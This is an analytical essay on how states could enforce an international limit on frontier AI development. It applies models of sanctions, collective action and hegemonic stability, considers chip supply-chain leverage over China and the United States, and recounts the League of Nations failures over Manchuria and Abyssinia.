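These results count against the strict prediction that nobody will ever pay to punish. They are weaker evidence about governments, which could risk a recession or a war by punishing, where a player loses only a few dollars. A government that wants to impose sanctions must also first face the companies that would lose money, so it can't act immediately as an angry player can.

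In *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), an experiment closer to treaty-making, groups managed a shared resource, could discuss how to conserve it, and chose their own penalties. 96% of the groups agreed on a conservation plan, but only about a third set up penalties, and more than half decided against them. The groups with penalties conserved more, and those that coordinated their punishments did best. Since groups chose their own systems, the more cooperative ones may simply have been more willing to adopt penalties. Still, the participants found it much easier to agree on a rule than on how to enforce it, even without a great power among them.

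### What a punisher can gain for itself

Thompson is more hopeful about sanctions between states because a state that punishes may gain benefits it does not have to share. His model has a potential violator, a powerful state that might impose sanctions, and a third state representing the rest of the world. The powerful state weighs the harm from ignoring the violation against the material losses from sanctions, plus political damage if the rest of the world opposes them.

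Suppose the powerful state would lose 10 by ignoring the violation and 6 by imposing sanctions. It will impose sanctions even without international support if opposition would raise that 6 to 9, but it will need support if opposition would raise it to 11. A violator that expects sanctions will comply if they would hurt it more than complying would.

A state can have several selfish reasons to punish a violator. If violations go unpunished, they may spread until an agreement that benefits the state collapses. It may want a reputation for toughness or for defending the law, and sanctions can provide both. Companies and voters at home may demand action because a foreign violation harms them. With AI, laboratories that have stopped frontier work would have strong reason to complain about a foreign competitor that had not, though chip exporters would probably lobby against sanctions.

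International institutions can help by clarifying the rule, establishing that a state broke it, and giving other governments some evidence that the punisher is not just pursuing its own ambitions. In Thompson's model, this mainly lowers the political cost. He expects the material cost to be low when the punisher is much stronger than its target, but a great-power defector would not be that weak. If sanctions cost 15 in the example above, even full diplomatic approval would not make them worthwhile. Supporters would have to share the cost, as other countries did in 1991 by contributing money and supplies to the American-led war to free Kuwait.

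Private gains also make enforcement selective. A government that punishes to weaken a rival has little reason to punish a friend for the same offence.

### Why good compliance can be misleading

States keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties contain serious penalties. Some scholars conclude that penalties hardly matter. The best known, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, think that breaches usually come from unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances. They recommend consultation, technical help and greater openness, and regard trying to write sanctions into treaties as largely a waste of time.

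In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states have a good record of complying with treaties, but argue that governments tend to choose treaties they can easily keep. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

In one example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. The threat of restoring the full tariff for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

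The history of arms control partly supports them. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second, in 1979, would have let their total stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The naval limits that the great powers agreed at Washington in the early 1920s were much more ambitious, and several signatories broke them. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

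The main exceptions are the later treaties that abolished intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals. Downs and colleagues question how deep these treaties were, because the standard of comparison is the earlier behaviour of the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. Their doubt is less persuasive for the missile treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

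A limit on frontier AI would require the leading states to give up something they now regard as vital to their economies and armies. Their record of keeping easier treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would keep this one. The penalty would have to outweigh whatever the violator expected to gain, and a government that expected lasting military superiority might accept years of sanctions to get it. The tariff model's assumption that the injured country can always retaliate in the next period is too optimistic here, because retaliation might be impossible once the violator had built what it wanted.

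Downs and colleagues also describe a case in which better design made enforcement much easier. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check a ship's equipment more easily than its discharges at sea, and any port could detain a violator and lose little by doing so. Limits on chips have a similar advantage over limits on what people do with them. But a great power can keep its data centres at home, whereas tankers have to enter foreign ports, where they can be detained.

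### Leaving a treaty and cheating on it

States can also avoid an obligation legally, by never joining the treaty or by withdrawing from it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) considers this the more basic problem. He explains why with an example of a joint effort by five countries. Each country that takes part gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, itself included. A country acting alone loses 1, but if all five take part, each gains 11 (5 × 3 − 4).

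Even if every country that signs the treaty keeps its word, only two of the five sign in equilibrium. They gain 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each without contributing anything. An outsider that joined would gain only 5 (3 × 3 − 4), so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop contributing too and both would get nothing.

The threat of punishment may not deter cheating, because the members can always meet again and agree to forgive. In a repeated version of the game, the other members punish a cheat by suspending their contributions for one period while the cheat contributes alone to make amends. With three members, each punisher gets a payoff of 3 in that period but would get 5 if they all resumed cooperation immediately, so the threat is not credible. With two members, the threat is credible because the punisher gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving.

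Larger groups can cooperate fully only when each country gains little from it. Suppose taking part costs a country 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. As many as 150 countries could then sustain full cooperation, but each would receive 150 in benefits at a cost of 149, a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve the least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating. But in his model, all countries are identical and can punish others only by ceasing to cooperate. A treaty with other penalties might do better.

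Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter free riders can enforce compliance without further difficulty. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so a penalty severe enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating.

An AI agreement would therefore need penalties for outsiders as well as members, since otherwise a great power could escape punishment by withdrawing before it started the forbidden work. But Barrett assumes that every country can see what the others do. Cheating in secret gains a state time that leaving openly does not, so an AI agreement would have to deter cheating separately from withdrawal. One defector could also do far more damage than in his example. If a single forbidden project removed most of the benefit of restraint, a threat by the other members to resume their own development would be credible because they might well carry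 it out, but doing so would restart the race.

### Trade penalties and the Montreal Protocol

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. It bans trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, but in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* Barrett explains why the threat to restrict trade was credible. If members had cut their production but kept trading with non-members, manufacturing would have moved to countries outside the treaty. The ban protected the members' own cuts, so they had a direct interest in enforcing it.

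The ban also affects whether countries join. A country loses little by staying outside a treaty with few members, but once most of its trading partners have joined, it does better to join too. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. If governments can persuade enough countries to join at the start, the rest have their own reasons to follow. Poorer countries also received money to cover their costs. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and this worked.

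The ozone treaty was, however, an unusually easy case. Barrett argued in his 1998 paper that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Downs and colleagues add that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. The trade penalties sustained an agreement that few rich countries had much reason to break.

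A ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside an AI agreement would protect the members as well as punish the outsiders, because the chips could otherwise go into systems that the members had agreed not to build. Members would still lose the revenue from those sales, and the ban would work only as long as they controlled the supply.

If the United States and China both joined the treaty, most other countries would have good reason to join. If either stayed out and could make enough chips of its own, it could also supply other outsiders, giving countries a second group to join. Trade penalties could therefore do a lot to bring in other countries, but much less to stop the United States or China from leaving.

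## Whether enforcement needs one dominant power or a small group is enough

If trade penalties did not stop the United States or China, other states would have to decide whether to do more to stop them. Their decision would depend partly on how much each had at stake. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that free riding makes it hard for large groups to produce public goods. But he thought that some small groups could produce them, as Keohane explains in *After Hegemony* (1984). One member may gain so much from a public good that it provides the good alone. Or a few members may watch one another closely enough that each keeps contributing, for fear that the rest will stop if it does.

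According to hegemonic stability theory in international relations, the world needs one dominant state to provide order. Critics have developed rival theories in which a few states can provide it together.

### The case for one stabiliser

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the best-known case for a single leader in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought that the slump of the 1930s had several causes and that a properly guided world economy might have corrected it, but that this required "one stabilizer". According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he wanted the leader to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, lend more abroad when business was bad, and act as lender of last resort in a panic. Kirkus Reviews, summarising the book when it came out, said that by the early 1930s Britain was putting the pound and domestic employment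 first, and the United States was unwilling to take over. The United States already had the world's largest economy, so Kindleberger's example shows that a state can be strong enough to lead and still refuse.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought that dominant powers build international institutions around their own interests, as Stone, Slantchev and London note in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008). Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. A benevolent hegemon pays for order and lets others benefit, while a coercive hegemon makes them contribute. A benevolent enforcer of an AI agreement would have to value success at more than the entire cost, but a coercive one could make others cover much of it.

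Cohen writes in *International Political Economy* (2008) that the theory led American research on the international economy for two decades and then faded. Its supporters generalised mainly from two periods of unusually open trade, one under British leadership in the late nineteenth century and one under American leadership in the mid-twentieth. Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". They describe the results of tests on trade as mixed, though some statistical studies link a dominant power to the absence of major war. Governments handled debts, tariffs and exchange rates better after the Second World War than after the First. Kindleberger wrote in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) that this might reflect either American leadership or the growth of economic knowledge.

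Emergency lending is also very different from punishing a great power. A country that receives a loan has no reason to retaliate.

### How rules can outlast the state that made them

Keohane accepts that hegemons often matter when states first set up rules. The United States used its power to build the main economic institutions after 1945. During and just after the war, it controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made American plans harder for Britain to resist.

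Keohane argues that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they need not collapse when the hegemon declines. Governments that expect to deal with each other for years have reason not to cheat, because they may lose the other side's cooperation later. Institutions help them see who is cheating. They can also reserve some benefits for members, as the International Energy Agency does with its emergency oil-sharing scheme. When Keohane was writing, only seven leaders attended the main economic summits, few enough for each to notice what the others did.

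Ties outside an agreement can help to enforce it. Keohane illustrates this with two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to betray each other. Ordinarily each would do better by confessing, whatever the other did. But if both belong to the Mafia, neither confesses, because an informer can expect his associates to murder him. States face milder threats of this kind. An ally that refused to help punish a violator might lose trade or military protection unrelated to the broken rule.

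*After Hegemony* is mainly about rich market economies bargaining over money, trade and oil, and its argument applies only partly to AI. Keohane points out that governments can usually stop cooperating with a partner that cheats, but with AI they might discover the cheating too late. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create, but no AI agreement exists yet, so states would first have to create one, which is where a hegemon helps most. However, Keohane notes that new institutions usually grow out of older ones, and several governments already coordinate their controls on chip exports.

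*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a few great powers may together have the strength and worldwide interests to act as a "group hegemon", but that they also need an institution to shape their behaviour. Without one, distrust and poor information could still keep them from acting.

### The smallest sufficient group

Snidal rejects the assumption that states cannot act collectively without a hegemon. He treats hegemonic stability as a special case and argues that a hegemon's decline can even improve the outcome. Other states can then no longer count on the hegemon to do everything, so they have more reason to contribute.

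Suppose that stopping a violator costs 100 in total and is worth 30 to each of ten states. One state acting alone loses 70, and three sharing the cost equally also lose, because each pays about 33. Four pay 25 each and gain 5 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop enforcing and the one that left loses its gain of 5, so none has a reason to leave. The economist Thomas Schelling used the letter *k* for the smallest number of participants that can gain without anyone else's help, which is four here. Later writers call such a group a k-group.

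The six outsiders gain 30 each and contribute nothing. A fifth member would reduce each member's share of the cost to 20 but make the group less stable, because any of the five could leave, knowing that the other four would carry on, and gain 30 instead of 10.

A state that values success at 120 acts alone and gains 20. A hegemon that enforces a rule by itself is the case in which *k* is one. In an intermediate case, a state with a stake of 90 would lose by acting alone, but it needs only one ordinary partner if it contributes 75 and the partner contributes 25. Large states often organise such efforts because, as Keohane pointed out in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), they have more incentive than small ones both to provide public goods and to arrange for others to help.

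A group gains only if its members' stakes add up to more than the cost. With ten states that each value success at 30, the results are:

| Cost of stopping the violator | Smallest group that gains | Gain for each member |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 200 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 290 | 10 | 1 |
| 400 | none | – |

If the violator is so strong that stopping it costs 400, no group gains by trying, because all ten states together value success at only 300. A hegemon would not necessarily solve this, since replacing one of the ten with the state whose stake is 120 raises the total only to 390. The number of enforcers therefore matters less than how their combined stake compares with the violator's power to resist.

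That ratio would improve if states feared the forbidden project more. If each of the ten states valued successful enforcement at 60, seven could together bear a burden of 400. Enforcers could also reduce the burden of punishment on themselves by controlling something that the violator needs and cannot easily replace.

By this arithmetic, a small group can gain by acting, but it may still fail to form. Any four of the ten states could form the group, which allows 210 combinations, and every state would rather gain 30 as an outsider than 5 as a member. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, with four volunteers instead of one. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, argues that critics of hegemonic stability theory overstate their case, because the theory captures real obstacles to cooperation, such as governments' lack of information about one another. Governments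 may also care about relative power. An agreement could in theory benefit every member and leave the balance between them unchanged, but Gowa considers the conditions for this very hard to meet.

A stronger leader does not necessarily attract more followers. In the model of Stone and colleagues, a leading state chooses its partners and how much effort to demand from them. If one partner stops contributing, everyone stops for a set number of rounds. Small states are the first to drop out when the leader asks for more, because their own contributions add little to what they receive. In simulations with partners of varied sizes, making the leader about 50% larger raised the effort it demanded from 5.0 to 7.4 and reduced the coalition's share of the other states' wealth from 62% to 54%.

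The punishment in this model would work badly for AI. If one enforcer stopped helping, the others would have to punish it by suspending all enforcement, which would leave the violator free to continue. A penalty aimed only at the enforcer that stopped helping, such as a secondary sanction, would avoid this.

### When the violator has friends

So far the other states have at worst stood aside, but a great-power defector would have allies and trading partners that wanted enforcement to fail. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) models states that disagree about whether a joint action is desirable. Each state can spend its resources for or against the action, which succeeds only if the supporters outspend the opponents by at least a fixed amount.

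In the example of the ten states, this means that each state siding with the violator makes enforcement much harder. If one of the ten sides with the violator and spends 30 on helping it, the enforcers have to spend 130, and the smallest sufficient group grows from four states to five. With two such states it grows to six, and with three it grows to seven, which is every state still available. With four, the enforcers would have to spend 220, but success is worth only 180 to the remaining six states combined, so they give up. When a state changes sides, the enforcers lose its contribution and must also overcome its resistance.

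The dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops shows how such a contest can draw in other countries. European restrictions cut imports of American modified maize from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. Schneider and Slantchev write that the United States threatened to cut off aid to African countries that restricted modified crops, while the EU spent heavily to offset the possible loss and threatened import bans. When Egypt withdrew its support for an American trade complaint, the United States pulled out of free trade talks with it. In a dispute over AI, third countries could face similar pressure from both sides.

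If the states in the model interact only once, success is never certain unless all of them support the action. If supporters put in just enough effort to succeed, one opponent can block them with a little effort. If they put in more to be safe and no opponent resists, each supporter wishes it had done less.

Two solutions become possible when states deal with each other repeatedly. In a "coalition of the willing", only states that vote for an action share the burden of it, which tempts supporters to pose as opponents. "Universal burden-sharing" removes this temptation by making every state contribute after a successful vote. Both solutions work only if governments care enough about the future to be deterred by the threat that cooperation will end if anyone cheats. In one example with twenty states, even a 75% chance that each state favours an action is not enough if governments value the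 next round at less than roughly 80% of the present one.

In a third arrangement, states give resources to a neutral agent before they know whether they will support the next action. If enough of them vote for it, the agent uses the resources to carry it out. Otherwise, it returns them, minus its fee. This works even if governments care little about the future, but the agent has to hold enough to defeat the states that vote against the action. With twenty states, an action that takes 11 times one state's resources and a rule that twelve must vote in favour, the formula requires each state to hand over about 68% of its resources in advance, compared with about 55% if there were no resistance.

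Schneider and Slantchev assume that governments cannot predict which side they will take next time. This is plausible for a development bank that votes on many unrelated projects. But only a few great powers would be likely to violate an AI agreement, so most governments could guess which side they would take. A government that expected to side with the violator would be unlikely to pay into a fund for punishing it.

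### The chip-making states as a group of enforcers

The most promising small group may be the five places that dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. American companies design the leading chips and make some of the manufacturing equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips, and Japanese companies provide essential chemicals and equipment. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors.

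Dependence on specialised suppliers reduces the number of states that must act together, but only while the violator has no substitute. The Netherlands can deny a country the most advanced lithography machines without partners, since nobody else sells them. When several countries produce the same thing, as with memory chips, all of them have to refuse to supply it.

China's dependence is still substantial. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a model that began shipping in 2022. Only about 240,000 of these use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type that China can make itself, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign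 memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Memory is the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will have enough capacity for Huawei's processors as its advanced production grows from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Other Chinese companies add to the national total but compete with Huawei for the same supplies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon's plan to make half a million AI chips that year depends on SMIC's wafers and scarce memory.

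Smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Better manufacturing would take longer, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, Huawei's chips will probably stay three to four years behind.

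A violator needs only enough chips for one forbidden project, so it does not have to match Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the number for training a frontier model at tens of thousands. Huawei's 2026 output is far larger, and even the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough in theory, though each is only about half as fast as an H100. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A government that made such a project its highest priority might still accept delays and waste that a company would not, and it would also keep the chips it already had.

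The group's leverage will probably shrink, too. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, or half to three-quarters of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. A chip embargo might therefore slow a Chinese violation and limit its size, but it probably could not prevent one. The chip-making states could go further by refusing to service the equipment they have already sold to China, but that would provoke stronger retaliation.

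That retaliation would not affect the members equally. The Netherlands might lose sales, and the others could compensate it. Taiwan might face a Chinese blockade or invasion, and no payment from the other members would make up for that. A group whose combined stake exceeds its total losses can still fail if most of the losses fall on one member and the others cannot take them on.

Existing export controls show that these suppliers can restrict sales together, but they are weak evidence that a group could do so without a hegemon. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules in 2023 after American pressure. Washington also applies its controls to some foreign products made with American technology. Chinese companies built up their memory stockpile before one such set of rules took effect in December 2024. The American pressure and the controls on foreign products look more like Snidal's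 coercive hegemony than an agreement among equals.

If the United States were the violator, the other four would have considerable technical leverage. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its processors and largely on South Korean companies for their memory. Some chip production in the United States would continue, but replacing these suppliers would take years. But all four depend on the United States for much of their defence. Such ties might lead an ally to join an American embargo, but they would also make it very reluctant to impose one on the United States.

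## Collective security and the League of Nations' failures over Manchuria and Abyssinia

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 by the victors of the First World War, was the first worldwide attempt at collective security. Its members promised to act together against any member that went to war in breach of its commitments. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, they imposed no sanctions. When Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935, they imposed some sanctions but left out oil, and Italy took the capital seven months later. Japan and Italy were both great powers and no hegemon led the League, so the two failures seem to support the view that a group of states cannot discipline a strong one.

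### What collective security requires

The political scientists Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who defend collective security, think its main advantage is that an aggressor would face nearly every other state, whereas under ordinary alliances it may face a coalition only just strong enough to stop it. A government that expected to face nearly every other state would have little reason to attack.

Inis Claude, an American scholar sympathetic to collective security, described how much it demands. Members have to agree on who broke the rule and be willing to act even when the violator is a friend and the victim hardly matters to them. They also need enough combined power to defeat any single violator, so Claude assumed a "lonely aggressor" with an accomplice or two at most. The Kupchans likewise require that no state be too strong for the others to coerce, and they add that the great powers must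 have broadly compatible views of an acceptable international order. By about 1960 Claude had concluded that states would not meet such conditions.

John Mearsheimer, one of the theory's main critics, thinks the difficulty is trust. A state that relies on collective security may neglect its own alliances, leaving it in serious trouble if other states don't come to its aid. He gives several reasons they might not. Governments often disagree about who started a war, and each would like somebody else to do the fighting. Large coalitions form slowly, and even the United States needed more than six months to assemble the one that freed Kuwait in 1991. Democracies also want to debate a war before they enter it. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* makes this last point more generally, arguing that a pledge about a hypothetical future case can never fully bind a sovereign state if keeping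 it might mean war.

The Kupchans reply that members lose little if the system fails, because the states that feel threatened can still form an ordinary coalition. This is true only if they have kept the means to defend themselves. A state that had given up frontier AI development because others promised to enforce a ban might not have time to catch up.

### What the members had promised

On paper, the League's members accepted a strong obligation. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war in breach of its promises automatically counted as having committed an act of war against all the others. The others undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it "immediately", to stop non-members from dealing with it, and to support one another so that the losses would not fall too heavily on a few. The commitment to use force was weaker,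 because the League's Council, a small body on which the great powers had permanent seats, could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

Members of the League could go to war in some circumstances without breaching the Covenant. They had agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration or to the Council, and to wait three months after the result before fighting. If the Council members not involved in the dispute could not agree on a report, League members regained their freedom to act as they thought right. Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* includes the criticism that the guarantees under this arrangement were too uncertain for threatened states to safely reduce their own arms.

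Governments began to weaken Article 16 almost as soon as it took effect. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, an American law review article from soon after the Locarno treaties of 1925, describes the debate. The Scandinavian countries wanted to let the Council excuse members for whom sanctions would be dangerous. The Swedish government feared that a great power under blockade might occupy a small neighbour to protect its own trade. Switzerland, where about 15% of the population was foreign, objected to a rule that would have forced it to cut ties between its own residents.

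The most important disagreement was over who should decide whether a breach had occurred. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide, and an Italian delegate agreed that leaving the decision to each state would be dangerous. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state be free to judge for itself, and the British supported him.

The Dutch and British view prevailed. On 4 October 1921 the League's Assembly, in which every member had one vote, adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply Article 16. The fourth made it each member's duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred, according to Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a New Zealand newspaper's 1935 reprint of the text. The Council could give its opinion, propose a joint plan and recommend a starting date. Members could begin with mild measures and tighten them later, although Article 16 had called for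 a complete break at once. The Council could also let some states postpone their part. The resolutions were supposed to be provisional until the Covenant was formally amended, but the amendments never came into force.

A member that recognised a breach still had to impose sanctions, so the resolutions let a reluctant government avoid imposing them simply by not recognising the breach.

The United States had also stayed out. Its separate 1921 peace treaty with Germany specified that the Covenant did not bind it, and the Senate barred American representatives from League bodies unless Congress passed a law allowing them, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Any embargo would have left the world's largest economy free to take over the lost trade, and a naval blockade might have had to stop American ships. The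 1921 resolutions recommended only that members try to get non-members to cooperate.

Even in the fairly peaceful 1920s, the League was firmer with weak states than with strong ones. The threat of sanctions could be useful against small states. When Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania in 1921, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked for an urgent Council meeting to consider measures under Article 16, and the troops withdrew. But when Italy occupied the Greek island of Corfu two years later, a conference of the great powers' ambassadors settled the matter outside the League. France threatened to leave if the League took up the French occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial region.

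### Manchuria, 1931–1933

Japan kept troops in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, to guard a railway it controlled. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of this force staged an explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang) and blamed Chinese soldiers. The army then began to occupy the region without the Tokyo government's authorisation.

China appealed to the League three days later. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 to ask Japan to withdraw its troops by 16 November. Japan cast the one vote against, which was enough to block the decision under the procedure China had used. In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry, as Japan itself had proposed.

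The British politician Lord Lytton led the commission, which had one member each from Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Italy. It did not reach Manchuria until the spring of 1932, and by then the Japanese had set up a nominally independent state there called Manchukuo. The commission stayed for six weeks. Tokyo recognised Manchukuo in September, shortly before the commission published its report on 2 October, more than a year after the explosion.

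Lytton and his colleagues rejected Japan's main argument, that its military operations were legitimate self-defence, and found that Manchukuo could not have been formed without Japanese troops. They also accepted that Japan had real grievances against China, and proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. All five privately held Japan responsible for the explosion, but the French member, General Henri Claudel, insisted that the report not portray Japan as the aggressor. The report therefore gave the Japanese account of the explosion without comment on whether it was true.

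On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report based on Lytton's findings by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan again cast the only vote against, but this time China had brought the case under Article 15, which excluded the votes of the parties to the dispute. The Japanese delegation walked out. On 27 March Japan gave the two years' notice that the Covenant required for leaving the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors".

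The Assembly also set up a committee to coordinate the members' refusal to recognise Manchukuo. The United States had announced in January 1932 that it would not recognise gains made by force, a policy known as the Stimson Doctrine. Neither measure hurt Japan much. Several smaller members wanted to apply Article 16, but the great powers never invoked it. Japan had not declared war, and the Assembly had not formally found that it had resorted to war, so no government had to admit that its duty to impose sanctions had begun.

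On 27 February 1933 Britain stopped arms exports to both Japan and China, treating the attacker and the victim alike. It lifted the embargo two weeks later because no other government had joined. Japan held Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

### Abyssinia, 1935–1936

The League had much more warning of the Italian attack. In December 1934, Ethiopian troops fought soldiers in Italian service at Walwal, an oasis where Italy had built a fort well inside Ethiopian territory. More than 150 people died. Ethiopia appealed to the League on 3 January 1935. Four days later the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, signed an agreement with the Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini, that gave Italy some colonial territory and more or less a free hand in Ethiopia. In return, France hoped for Italian help against Germany.

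Mussolini began to mobilise in February, and Ethiopia appealed again in March. Britain stopped arms sales to both countries in July, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. Arbitrators spent the summer on the Walwal clash and cleared both sides in September. On 10 September Laval and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, privately agreed to limit any sanctions. They ruled out military action, a naval blockade and the closure of the Suez Canal, through which Italian troops and supplies travelled to East Africa.

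Italy invaded Abyssinia on 3 October. Four days later, the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant. Fifty members accepted this finding in the Assembly, but Austria, Hungary and Albania, which all had close ties to Italy, refused to accept it.

Sanctions began on 18 November, six weeks after the finding. The participating states stopped selling arms to Italy and lending it money, and they banned nearly all imports from it, which reduced the foreign currency Italy needed for imports. They also stopped exporting rubber, tin, aluminium, nickel, several other metals and transport animals to Italy. But they went on selling it oil, coal and finished steel, even though they had banned exports of iron ore.

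The organisers left these gaps because Italy could have bought the omitted goods from the United States or Germany. They instead chose goods that League members largely controlled. Germany's withdrawal from the League took effect in the same October. American exports to Italy increased, and the American share of Italy's oil imports rose from roughly 6% before the crisis to more than 17% by the end of 1935. The US government asked its oil companies to hold back but had no legal power to compel them.

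Domestic politics also interfered with the sanctions. In November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the embargo list. He had acted without instructions, and his prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, disowned the proposal. Many Catholics in Quebec admired Mussolini, and Mackenzie King's party depended on seats there.

In December, Hoare and Laval agreed on a secret plan to end the war by giving Italy control of large parts of Ethiopia. Mussolini said he would consider it, mostly to delay an oil embargo. The French press published the plan, the British public was furious, and Hoare resigned within days. Laval's government fell the following month. The plan was abandoned, but it had shown Mussolini that the League's two leading members would rather give him territory than fight Italy.

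The British government backed an oil embargo on 2 March 1936, but France asked for another attempt at mediation first. Five days later Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. After that, France would do nothing more to antagonise Italy. Emperor Haile Selassie left Ethiopia on 2 May, and Italian forces entered the capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May. The League's members lifted the sanctions on 15 July. In December 1937, Italy gave notice that it was leaving the League.

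### Why the members did so little

The two cases differ most in how quickly the members reached a verdict.

| | Manchuria | Abyssinia |
|---|---|---|
| Attack began | 18 September 1931 | 3 October 1935 |
| Formal finding against the attacker | 24 February 1933 | 7 October 1935 |
| Time from attack to finding | 17 months | 4 days |
| Economic sanctions | None | 18 November 1935 to 15 July 1936 |
| Result | Japan kept Manchuria until 1945 | Italy took the capital on 5 May 1936 |

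Slow procedure helped Japan, which used the time to secure its hold on Manchuria, but it cannot be the main explanation for both failures, because the League judged Italy almost at once and Italy still won. The League also acted quickly in 1939. The Office of the Historian records that it expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after the attack on Finland, without a single vote against, but the war went on. A faster inquiry in 1931 might have embarrassed the great powers, but nothing they did afterwards suggests that they would have acted on it.

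In Manchuria, the League's members had limited means to act against Japan. Britain was the strongest naval power among them, but its base at Singapore was unfinished, and its military chiefs thought its position in East Asia too weak to risk a war with Japan. The two countries best placed to put pressure on Japan were the United States, its largest customer, and the Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria, but neither belonged to the League. President Herbert Hoover also opposed economic sanctions because he thought they might lead to war. The Depression made things worse, since Britain had to abandon the gold standard three days after the explosion at Mukden. Under these conditions, even a determined group of League members might have failed.

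Military weakness explains less about the League's failure over Abyssinia. Italy was the weakest of the European great powers, imported nearly all its oil and most of its coal, and supplied its army through the Suez Canal, where Britain had troops. British naval planners expected to beat Italy but worried about losing ships that they might soon need against Japan or Germany. Claude's theory assumed a single, isolated aggressor, but by 1935 Britain had to consider Italy, Japan and Germany at once.

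Free riding also played a part. Sanctions spread the economic losses over about fifty countries, but almost all the military risk would have fallen on Britain, whose fleet was the likeliest target if Mussolini retaliated. Britain repeatedly asked France for a promise of naval support, and Laval was slow to give it. But most members took part in the sanctions, and some suffered real losses, including Yugoslavia, which had Italy as one of its largest customers. If free riding had been the whole problem, many of the smaller members would have found excuses not to join, since their contributions made little difference to the result.

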